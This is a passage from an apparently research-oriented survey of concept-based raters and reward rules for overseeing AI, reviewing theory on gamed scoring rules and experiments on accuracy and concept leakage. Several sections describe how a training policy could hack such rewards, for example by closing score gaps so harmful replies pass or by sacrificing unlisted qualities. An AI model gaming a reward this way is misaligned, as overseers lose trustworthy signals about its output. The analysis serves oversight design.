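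If the policy has raised its score by causing the rater to misjudge a text, a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the score with the text, and a better rater would help. But if the policy has made the text worse in a way that no listed concept covers, every score may be right. A better rater doesn't help then, and the reviewer has to notice what the list omits.

Leakage gives a policy more ways to fool the rater. The rule built on "apology" and "regret" detected harmful replies from a small gap between the two scores. A policy could learn wording that closes the gap, so that equally harmful replies pass the check.

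### When honest work can pay best

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines which kinds of effort a rule based only on visible features can encourage. In its classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher sees only the two marks. A unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to both marks. A unit spent cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework mark.

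Studying is therefore the slower way to raise either mark alone. But raising both marks as much as one unit of study does takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating plus 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in all. Because studying raises both marks with less effort, the teacher can choose weights that make it the best strategy. If marks rise in proportion to effort, a unit of study adds 2 × (test weight + homework weight) to the weighted score, while a unit of cheating adds 3 × the test weight and a unit of copying adds 3 × the homework weight. Studying is the best strategy as long as neither weight is more than twice the other.

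If cheating and copying each added 5, the student could match one unit of study with only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 units of cheating and copying. No choice of weights would then make the student study. More generally, the main theorem shows that if some rule that never penalises a higher feature value can make a given mix of effort optimal, some weighted sum can too. So if no weighted sum works, a soft-min will not work either, and the developers have to change the concepts or make the rater harder to fool.

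The example suggests choosing concepts so that honest work raises several scores at once, while each trick raises only one. For instance, reading a source raises the scores for both "cites a source" and "the claim matches the source", whereas padding a reply with references raises only the first.

The theorem counts ties as success, so it doesn't show that weighted sums are as dependable as other rules. In the example of truth and content, a truth weight of exactly 4 gives every division of effort the same reward. A balanced reply is then among the best responses, but the reward doesn't push the policy toward it. A rule that rewards only the lower of the two scores does, because 10 units of effort can raise both scores to at most 4 points, and any other split gives a lower reward. Developers can use this rule without knowing how much effort each score takes, but they have to put the two scores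 on a comparable scale.

In the model, effort never lowers a feature, but in text, a trick that raises the score on one concept can lower the score on another. For example, padding a reply with references also makes it less concise. Developers can therefore discourage a trick by also scoring a concept that the trick damages, an option the theorem does not consider.

### Weighting concepts that are easy to fake

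*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) looks for the weights that make a score most accurate when the people being scored can inflate it. The leading example is a credit score. Each visible feature is the sum of its natural level and a distortion. Distortion never improves a person's real quality, so the model covers only attempts to fool the rater. The cost of distorting a feature rises with the square of the distortion, so a person distorts each feature in proportion to its weight. Doubling a weight therefore doubles the distortion and quadruples its effect on the score, because the score multiplies the distortion by the weight.

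Ball finds that a feature's weight in the best score depends on how unevenly people can fake it, rather than on how easy it is to fake. If everyone inflates a feature by the same amount, the scorer can subtract that amount. If some people inflate it much more than others, the scorer can't tell whether a high value comes from high quality or from skill at gaming. The best score underweights some of these features, relative to how well they predict quality once people have responded to the rule, and overweights others to keep the total right on average.

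Training usually involves one policy rather than a population, so the comparable variation is across texts. A policy that adds the same apology to every answer raises all its "apology" scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. If a policy can invent convincing sources on obscure topics but not on familiar ones, its "well sourced" scores will mislead readers on the obscure topics, where they most need those scores.

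Ball's overweighting also depends on a decision-maker, such as a lender, who sees only the score and is free to interpret it. A training reward follows its formula automatically, which is closer to a variant in which the decision-maker commits to a formula in advance. In that variant, Ball finds that every weight should be smaller if the features' errors are unrelated. When training subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, halving all the weights has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Smaller weights therefore reduce optimisation, in addition to any change in the balance among concepts.

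### Qualities missing from the list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model how optimizing a reward sacrifices the qualities it leaves out. People care about several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them, and all the attributes draw on a shared resource. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally but reward only the first two. The shared resource limits the sum of the squares of the four attributes to 100.

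Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. One path that optimisation could take is:

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout training, while true value rises and then falls below where it started. Developers who checked only the first half of training would conclude that the reward worked.

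Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor at zero keeps the loss small. A single reply also has a floor, since it cannot be worse than entirely false, but the loss at that floor may still be serious.

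These proofs depend heavily on the assumption that qualities compete for a shared resource. Within a fixed word limit, for example, adding content leaves less room for careful qualification. Politeness and accuracy may hardly compete, in which case the proofs give little reason to expect that rewarding one will harm the other.

One remedy is to hold the unmentioned attributes constant, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. The other is to reward the attributes that people currently care about most, relative to how much of the shared resource they use, and to revise the choice as conditions change. This guarantees improvement only near the starting point, and only if the system does not waste resources.

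For AI agents that use tools, a list may also miss some of the qualities that need checking. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check and that each interacting pair of tools adds another. Ten tools that all interact would then add at least 10 + 45 = 55 qualities, and twenty would add at least 210. This quadratic growth is an assumption, but it gives a reason to doubt that a list written for short replies will be adequate for long tasks.

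### When a proxy is safe to optimise

An incomplete rule is not always dangerous. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward "unhackable" if it never ranks a policy above one that is better by the true objective. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true objective counts each clean room as 1 point. A reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a set of clean rooms above a better set. A reward that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

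Roughly, it is safe to leave qualities out if together they matter less than any single quality included. Concept lists can easily fail this test. In the refusal rule, the least important concept is "apology", with a weight of 1, and several small unlisted qualities could together matter more.

Coarse weights have a similar limit. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, scoring each room as 1 is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, equal scores rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, though they are worth only 2.5.

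These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A language model chooses its words with probabilities, which makes the condition much harder to meet. For example, the reward that ignores the kitchen was safe in those examples, but it ranks a robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, above one that always cleans the kitchen, although the first produces an average value of 0.5 and the second 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can vary its probabilities freely, even within a small region, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal.

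For a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable reward that differs from the true one, except in a case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. Such a reward may not exist if the policies' records of how often they take each action in each situation, treated as points, all lie on a single line. Choosing among five finished models is a finite case, but the theorem does not show that the developers' own rule is unhackable.

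The impossibility result also does not strictly cover every language model. It assumes a set of policies with "volume", in which a policy can change slightly in every possible direction. A network may not have that freedom, because it has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts. The definition of hackability is also very strict, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

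*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more practical definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to a reward that correlates with the true objective under a reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. For a concept rule, the natural reference policy is the model before training, and developers can estimate whether training made the model worse by having people compare outputs from before and after.

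### Secrecy and publication

Hiding a scoring rule seems an obvious way to prevent gaming. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they could not predict which ones the examiners would test. Ederer and colleagues analyse when hiding the rule works. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and the employer will pay by one of two formulas, chosen at random, that each reward a different task more heavily. A worker who dislikes risk balances effort between the tasks to avoid low pay under either formula.

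The random scheme can beat an open one only if the worker knows something the employer doesn't about how hard the tasks are, is sufficiently averse to risk, and is doing a job in which balanced effort is valuable. Standard reinforcement learning is not averse to risk, because it maximises average reward. Suppose the weights on truth and content are 3 and 1 half the time and 1 and 3 the other half. The policy responds as if both were 2. A unit of effort then adds 1 to the reward if spent on truth and 4 if spent on content, so all the effort still goes to content.

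Keeping fixed weights secret does even less, because they can be worked out from the rewards. Anyone who saw the concept scores and totals for three suitably different refusals could solve for the three weights in the refusal rule. A policy in training doesn't need to work out the weights, because training makes rewarded answers more likely whether or not the policy represents the rule. People can also game a secret rule to some extent. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study applicants who try to learn a hidden classifier and game what they have learned. They define a "price of opacity", the extra prediction error that secrecy causes, and give a condition under which it is positive and publishing is the better policy. Kleinberg and Raghavan also doubt that secrecy lasts, since decisions leak information about the rule and insiders gain an advantage.

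Publishing a rule therefore gives little help to the policy that is already training on it, and it lets outsiders object to a missing concept or a strange weight. Publication could give more help to a person who writes text for the rater but never sees a score, or to a model that reads the rule before training and can then try a high-scoring trick without first finding it by chance.

Developers can leave some concepts out of the reward so that training cannot respond to their scores. These scores can then show whether the policy has become worse in ways the reward doesn't capture, but they become less useful if developers repeatedly use them to choose which trained model to keep.

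### How far a policy resembles a worker

In one respect, a policy fits economists' picture of a self-interested worker better than most workers do, because training responds only to the reward. The comparison is looser for effort, since a policy does not get tired. Word limits and computing budgets provide some of the scarcity that the economic models need. The penalty for drifting from the starting model provides more, and its usual form, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives "effort" an exact meaning. If the starting model behaves in some way with probability p, making it always behave that way incurs a penalty of at least ln(1/p) multiplied by the penalty's strength. At a strength of 1, that minimum is 2.3 for a stock phrase that appears in one reply in 10, and 6.9 for careful checking that appears in one reply in 1,000. A trick that the starting model already uses often therefore incurs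 only a small penalty, even if a person would find it laborious.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the worker finds the best response to the rule and that the evaluator knows how every action affects every feature. Neither assumption fits training well. A policy improves by small steps from answers it happens to produce, so it may never discover the trick that would raise its score most. Developers cannot list the tricks in advance, so it is hard for them to check whether honest work is the easiest way to raise the scores. The pressure to game the rule also depends on how developers use it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who want only to pass a classifier with reasonably high probability, and who may not fully understand it. Similarly, a policy that needs only an "accept" verdict gains nothing more once it has passed. If the total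 is the reward, the pressure continues for as long as the score can rise.

The closest equivalent to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage is to use the concept scores to check the model's output but leave them out of its reward. Giving the model the same reward for every output would teach it nothing, but it already has habits from earlier training, much as their contractor does some careful work without a bonus. By the logic of their contractor example, leaving the scores out of the reward is better when no concept captures the most important quality and the model already has a fair amount of it.

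## Experiments on the accuracy cost of deciding through named concepts

The theory compares ideal rules, but a developer has to choose between real systems, such as one that decides through concepts and one, called a black box, that goes straight from the text to a verdict. Researchers test both on the same cases to measure how deciding through concepts changes accuracy. The results range from losses of about 20 percentage points to gains of about the same size, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

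### Bird photographs and knee x-rays

The 2020 experiments by Koh and colleagues are still a useful reference because the concept models and the black boxes used the same kinds of network. The x-ray figures below are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The bird figures are the share of photographs in which the model misidentified the species.

| Model | X-ray error (10 concepts) | Bird error (112 concepts) |
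|---|---|---|
| Concepts, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Concepts, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concepts, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Radiologists assign the severity grade from these same clinical signs, so the list covers most of what the grade depends on. On the birds, the bottleneck raised error by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The models got only about 3% of the 112 bird concepts wrong, but that is still about four mistakes per photograph.

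The network in the last row, which predicts the concepts in parallel with the answer, did better than the ordinary network on both tasks, so training on concept labels helps even when the answer is not decided through the concepts. On birds, the joint model is 3.7 points less accurate than this network, compared with 2.4 points less accurate than the ordinary one. A comparison that gives concept labels only to the concept model will therefore tend to understate how much accuracy is lost by deciding through concepts.

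Koh and colleagues also worked out when a bottleneck should help. They assume that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts and that every relationship is linear. With unlimited data, the ratio of the independent concept model's avoidable error to the ordinary model's is then at most

((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input variables, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input variables and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the ratio is at most (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1. The x-ray results fit this picture, since the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The calculation says nothing about incomplete lists.

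To simulate interventions, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the values that experts had recorded. Correcting two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Before any corrections, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two. It was the most accurate once all ten concepts were right, because its formula had been fitted to true values. A joint model that put very little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when they were corrected. On birds, corrections helped the independent and sequential models but not the standard joint one, which had been the most accurate of the three before corrections.

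Accuracy before correction is thus a poor guide to how much a reviewer's corrections will help. The form of the rule that combines the concepts also matters. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that graded the x-rays with a single linear layer, accuracy before correction was similar but corrections helped less. They could not explain this result, which matters for oversight because its concept rules are nearly always linear.

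In a further test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, such as a forest path, and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, while the concept models' errors were between 48.2% and 49.6%. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them. The researchers caution that another list of concepts or another change in the data might show no such benefit.

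### Text, with concepts that a language model proposes

In those experiments, people chose and labelled the concepts. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, gave both jobs to GPT-4. Their system, the Text Bottleneck Model, starts with an empty list and looks for texts that its current concepts cannot tell apart. For example, two restaurant reviews might both praise the food and atmosphere, while only the three-star one complains about a limited menu. GPT-4 then proposes a new concept, such as "menu variety", and the system keeps it if accuracy on a sample of the training texts improves enough. After 30 rounds, the list has at most 30 concepts. GPT-4 rates a text as +1, 0 or −1 on each concept, and a linear layer combines the ratings.

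The researchers used about 250 texts for training and 250 for testing on most of their 12 datasets. Nine of the tasks have accuracy figures:

| Task | GPT-4 through concepts | GPT-4 directly | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Product reviews | 97.2% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Sentiment of poems | 80.0% | 62.8% | 82.0% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 86.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
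| News topic | 86.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Patent category | 46.4% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| Purpose of a scientific citation | 72.4% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
| Fake news | 75.5% | 84.2% | 95.0% |
| Partisan news | 80.4% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

The comparison with GPT-4 answering directly is the closest to oversight, because the same model reads the text in both cases. On five tasks the two results differ by at most a point, or two or three texts in a test of 250. The concept rule is well ahead on poems and well behind on fake news. The concept rule had the advantage of more labelled data, because the system used about 250 labelled texts to build its list and fit its weights, while GPT-4 answering directly saw at most 10 examples.

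GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model that also learned from labelled texts, beat the concept rule on six tasks and tied with it on two. The 14-point gap on patents probably has little to do with the concept bottleneck, since GPT-4 did about as badly without it. On the remaining three datasets, which require predicting a number such as a star rating, the concept rule's mean squared error averaged 0.671, compared with 0.593 for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 0.783 for GPT-4 predicting directly.

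Fake news was hard partly because GPT-4 could not score the concepts reliably. When crowd workers scored the same concepts, the median correlation between their scores and GPT-4's was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but 0.32 for fake news. One of the concepts was "fact checking", which GPT-4 rated without access to outside sources. Ludan and colleagues add that concepts may interact. For instance, whether a claim is accurate can depend on when it was made, and a weighted sum of separate scores cannot express this dependence.

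They also inspected the concepts for six of the datasets and judged that 25% duplicated another concept and 15% amounted to the task itself. They call the latter "leakage", but it is a different problem from scores that carry hidden information. Even if the rater scores such a concept perfectly, a reviewer who asks why a text got its verdict learns little more than the verdict.

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) replaces concepts one at a time, because a method that only adds concepts cannot remove poor early choices. The method drops a concept, summarises half of the data for a language model and asks the model for substitutes. It then accepts or rejects a substitute according to how well the new set of concepts predicts the other half. The final prediction averages over the sets visited during the search, so it is a little harder to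 interpret than a single formula.

They tested it on 37 small bird tasks, each a choice among related species, with 4 to 10 concepts that GPT-4o-mini scored:

| Source of the concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeated replacement | 68.0% |
| 312 features that people had listed and labelled | 65.8% |
| Adding concepts from misclassified cases, as Ludan and colleagues do | 53.8% |
| 370 concepts that a language model suggested without seeing the data | 55.5% |
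| None (image network) | 66.4% |

The lead over the image network is small, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. The network was also a fairly weak baseline, because Feng and colleagues retrained only its last layer and it overfitted the small datasets. The differences among the concept models are more informative, because changing the source of the concept list changed accuracy by up to 14 points, far more than the gap between the model with the best list and the image network.

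Feng and colleagues also added four concepts from doctors' notes to a hospital's existing model for predicting which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 patients. Clinicians rated the concepts' relevance 2.5 out of 3 on average. But the existing model had no access to the notes, so the gain shows that the notes contain useful information and does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using the bottleneck.

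### Near-perfect scores with hundreds of concepts

Much larger lists can remove the loss almost entirely. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each possible answer and got 208 to 476 per dataset. They scored each text on each concept by how closely their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, matched. They then trained a smaller language model to reproduce those scores, and a linear layer turned the scores into an answer. The black box was the same smaller model, fine-tuned to answer directly.

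| Dataset | Concepts, raw scores | Concepts, corrected scores | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With raw scores, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by one to five points, and the correction removed nearly all of that loss. However, the correction uses the right answer for each training text to set to zero the scores of all concepts that ChatGPT had proposed for other answers. For example, a negative review might praise the food but complain about the price. If "amazing flavors" came from the list for positive reviews, its training score becomes zero, even though the review does mention them. The model thus learns a score that means something like "amazing flavors, in a review that is positive overall", so the score's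 name no longer describes everything it measures.

Human raters who saw the texts with the highest scores for a concept rated the match between concept and texts at 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for an earlier method. But the concept and the answer are likely to agree in the highest-scoring texts, so the raters would seldom have seen the mixed reviews.

A second experiment gives a rough measure of how well a concept's score matches its name. Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, and 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found clear signs of overpricing in 79% of them. In the other 564, the "overpriced" score had changed the classification without such evidence.

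Sun and colleagues also built a version that writes text. They added a layer of unnamed values alongside the concepts, because the concepts alone could not supply enough information to choose the next word. Turning up a concept such as "sport" steered the news text to the chosen topic 85% of the time when the model was trained to remove concept information from the unnamed layer, and 52% of the time without that training.

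### Harms and benefits of a request

Deciding whether an AI system should answer a request is closer to oversight than sorting reviews is. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, built a system that bases this decision on an explicit list of consequences. Two small language models, trained on examples from larger ones, list the people whom a helpful answer could affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. They label each effect with its likelihood, its severity and whether it is immediate. A rule then multiplies the weights for each effect's labels and adds up the results, counting harms as positive and benefits as negative. If the total is above zero, the rule classifies the request as "unsafe". The researchers fitted the rule's 28 weights to 500 labelled requests.

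For the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", the total was −0.05, just on the safe side. The three largest harms, all under "deception", contributed 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07. The largest benefits, such as businesses using the explanation to train their staff, contributed −0.13 each. An organisation that wanted a stricter filter could raise the weight on deception by a fifth. Those three harms alone would then add another 0.07, changing the verdict to "unsafe".

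The researchers used F1 scores to compare SafetyAnalyst with nine moderation systems and GPT-4. An F1 score combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that the system flags. WildGuard had the highest average F1 score of the nine moderation systems.

| Benchmark | Requests | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
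| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| Average by number of requests | | 81.2 | 71.7 | 81.6 |

SafetyAnalyst's overall lead of almost 10 points over WildGuard comes mainly from SORRY-Bench, which supplies 55% of the requests. If each row of the results table counts equally, SafetyAnalyst averages 86.6, WildGuard 87.0 and GPT-4 89.6. WildGuard failed on SORRY-Bench requests in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil, probably because its underlying model can't process those languages well rather than because it doesn't use named concepts.

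The benchmarks also provide little evidence about false alarms, because only WildGuardTest mixes safe and unsafe requests. A system that flagged everything would score 100 on the others. SafetyAnalyst scores below WildGuard and GPT-4 on both parts of WildGuardTest, though it trails GPT-4 by only 2 to 2.5 points. That is a small loss for a readable rule, especially since SafetyAnalyst's two models are much smaller than GPT-4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts, because it lacks a baseline in which the same small model is trained on the same requests to give a verdict directly.

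A person can check the rule's 28 weights, but the effects it adds up are harder to check because there are so many. The typical harmful request produces about 15 affected parties, 3.9 harmful actions for each party and 3.6 effects for each action. That makes roughly 210 harmful effects, plus about as many beneficial ones. Crowd workers found only 54% of the harmful effects and 56% of the beneficial ones plausible. The verdicts can be much better than the individual entries because errors partly cancel out in a long sum. The length of the list may also help separate harmful requests from benign ones, which produce only about 90 harmful effects each. If so, the verdict depends partly on how much the models write, which is not a named concept.

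Some of the labels have little effect on the verdict. When the researchers shuffled the severity labels, F1 on the plain part of WildGuardTest only fell from 90.9 to 90.7, so a reviewer who corrected severities would rarely change a verdict. Shuffling the likelihood labels lowered F1 to 82.0. A benefit counted for only 7.6% as much as a comparable harm.

Including a concept on the list also doesn't help if the rater fails to notice that it applies. When asked about a post that urges parents to feed honey to infants, SafetyAnalyst missed the physical danger, although physical harm is on its list. SafetyAnalyst is also slower than WildGuard, taking 6.12 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware compared with 0.22 seconds.

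### Grades and rewards

Grading students' written answers resembles scoring an AI system's output against a rubric. *REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets: short answers in computer science, essays, and answers to reading questions. Three experts wrote seven or eight concepts for each dataset, such as "factual correctness" and "terminology usage". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the responses, and the experts checked the labels. The researchers trained a smaller model to predict the concept levels, then froze it and fitted a linear layer that gives the grade.

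Between the two steps, the system adjusts each score for noise. If a concept is unrelated to the others, the system multiplies its score by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the measurement error. With V = 0.04, a fairly reliable score with N = 0.01 keeps 80% of its value, and an unreliable one with N = 0.04 keeps half. The adjustment also uses the scores of related concepts, so the adjusted score for "terminology usage" may partly reflect "factual correctness". To explain a grade, a reviewer would have to look at both the original and adjusted scores.

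Zhao and colleagues tested five underlying models on the three datasets, and the concept version had a higher macro-F1 than the same model without concepts in 12 of 15 comparisons. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the possible grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. GPT-2 gained the most, rising from 41.6 to 61.5 on the short answers, and T5 lost the most, falling 2.2 points on the essays.

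These gains probably come in good part from the expert-checked concept labels, which the black boxes were not given. The black boxes were also weak. The paper is from 2026, but its fine-tuned models are BERT, BART, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, all from 2020 or earlier. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models that graded from a prompt, gave the right grade to 7% of the short answers, when random guessing on a six-level scale would get about 17%. This suggests a mismatch with the grading scale more than a limit on what prompted models can do. The paper did not test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had labelled the concepts, as graders. The experiment shows that concepts can improve a small model, but it doesn't test how a concept rule compares with a current model's overall grade.

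Zhao and colleagues also adapted the method of Sun and colleagues to grading. The original method had matched black-box models on reviews and news, but the adapted version failed, giving practically every answer the most common grade.

In the intervention experiments, setting concepts to wrong values lowered accuracy by 30 to 45 points, which confirms that the grade depends on them, but setting them to their true values improved accuracy little or not at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the linear layer handles exact labels less well because it learned from predicted scores. A simpler explanation may be that they corrected the concepts the model was most confident about, which were the least likely to need correcting.

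Concept bottleneck reward models apply the design to training. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) used ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity, and GPT-4o labelled which of two responses did better on each. The reward is a weighted sum, but a network sets the weights separately for each prompt. For example, verbosity might lower the reward when a user asks for a short summary and raise it when a user asks for a detailed report. A reviewer can read the weights for each prompt but can't see why the network chose them.

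The researchers report that preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picks the preferred response, stayed "comparable" across methods of choosing which concept labels to collect. They did not compare the concept model with a black box, so this is no evidence that the concept bottleneck preserves accuracy. The best method made the concept scores accurate sooner, yet preference accuracy hardly changed. A reward model can therefore predict preferences equally well with better or worse concept scores, which is a problem for auditors because they can't judge the scores from its preference accuracy.

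### When "no accuracy cost" is good news

A fair comparison would use the same model and the same labels with and without named concepts. Few of these experiments do, and the ones that come closest suggest that deciding through concepts lowers accuracy by a few points on many tasks and by much more on some. With stronger current models, the gap could be smaller or larger, because they would score concepts more reliably but also give better overall grades.

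The choice of concepts affects accuracy at least as much as the bottleneck itself. A list that covers the task, like the radiologists' signs, may lose no accuracy. A list fitted to labelled examples usually predicts better than one written without them, but it can include concepts that merely restate the answer. People who write a list for oversight may also leave out a useful predictor on purpose. A moderation team might accept lower accuracy to avoid counting a user's dialect, even if dialect predicted harm in the data.

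Matching the black-box model's accuracy is good evidence for the design if the concept list plausibly covers the task, people agree with the scores, and accuracy does not fall when they replace scores with true values. The x-ray models passed this test. The Text Bottleneck Model's results on reviews are also fairly convincing, since ratings limited to +1, 0 and −1 leave less room for leakage.

The same match is a warning sign when the list clearly lacks something the task needs. Eight concepts about writing style should not be enough to detect false news stories, and if they seem to be, the likely explanations are leakage or a quirk of the dataset. With such a list, a rule that loses ten points of accuracy is easier to trust, and people can use its mistakes to find which concepts to add.

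## Experiments that measure leakage in trained concept models

Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a concept model's scores leak, so researchers have looked for other evidence since 2021. That year, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the most influential pixels, to study which parts of an image affect a concept score. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that these maps covered irrelevant background as well as the place where the concept appears. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed their two remedies, yes/no scores in sequence and the side channel. Later experiments try to measure how much information leaks and how much accuracy is lost when the leakage is stopped.

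### Comparing scores with true values

The simplest test, from Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment, checks whether scores for irrelevant concepts predict the answer better than guessing. It does not cover relevant concepts, which make up most of a working rule.

To cover the whole list, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compute a score called LEAK:

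1. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first.
2. They fit one linear classifier to the true values of the first concept and another to the model's scores for it. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's.
3. They repeat this with the first two concepts, then the first three, until they have used the whole list.
4. They count negative gaps as zero, average all the gaps, and divide by the largest average the gaps could have had.

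Suppose a model has three concepts, added to the list one at a time. Predicting the answer from their true values gives F1 scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and predicting it from the model's scores gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.05. The negative gap counts as zero, so the average gap is 0.2. The F1 scores for the true values average 0.5, so the average gap can be at most 0.5, and LEAK is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The early steps matter most, because the first concepts barely relate to the answer and their true values should predict it badly.

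Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure information instead of F1. For each concept, they take the share of uncertainty about the answer that the score removes and subtract the share that the true value removes. If the true value of "apology" removes 10% of the uncertainty about a verdict and the rater's score removes 25%, the leakage for "apology" is 0.15. Their concepts-task leakage score is the average over all concepts, again with negative values set to zero. They use a companion score to make the same comparison between pairs of concepts. Because the concepts-task score measures each concept separately, it can miss a signal that appears only when a rule compares two scores, as with "fur" and "tail" for cats and dogs.

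Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage from all the scores together. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concept values and another from the true values plus the model's scores. Their estimate is how much lower the second classifier's log loss is than the first's. On artificial data with 30 levels of leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the actual amount. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. Some estimates were negative, although information can't be negative, so a small estimate may be noise.

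Parisini and colleagues also checked whether their leakage scores predict what happens when people correct a model. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value and measured how far the model fell short of a rule fitted to true values. Two models trained on pictures of 3D shapes differed only in how much weight training had put on the concepts. Both got every concept and every answer right before correction, but after full correction one was still right every time and the other only about a third of the time. Accuracy before correction could not have revealed this difference, but both leakage scores were clearly higher for the second model. Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

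### Labels from vision-language models

Most developers have no expert labels for their concepts, so they take labels from a general-purpose AI model. Debole and colleagues tested how this affects leakage in three families of image models. Two of them use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text:

- **Language in a Bottle** uses CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's description directly as the concept score.
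- **Label-free models** train a network to reproduce CLIP's similarities.
- **Vision-language-guided models** train a network on labels from Grounding DINO, which finds described objects in images.

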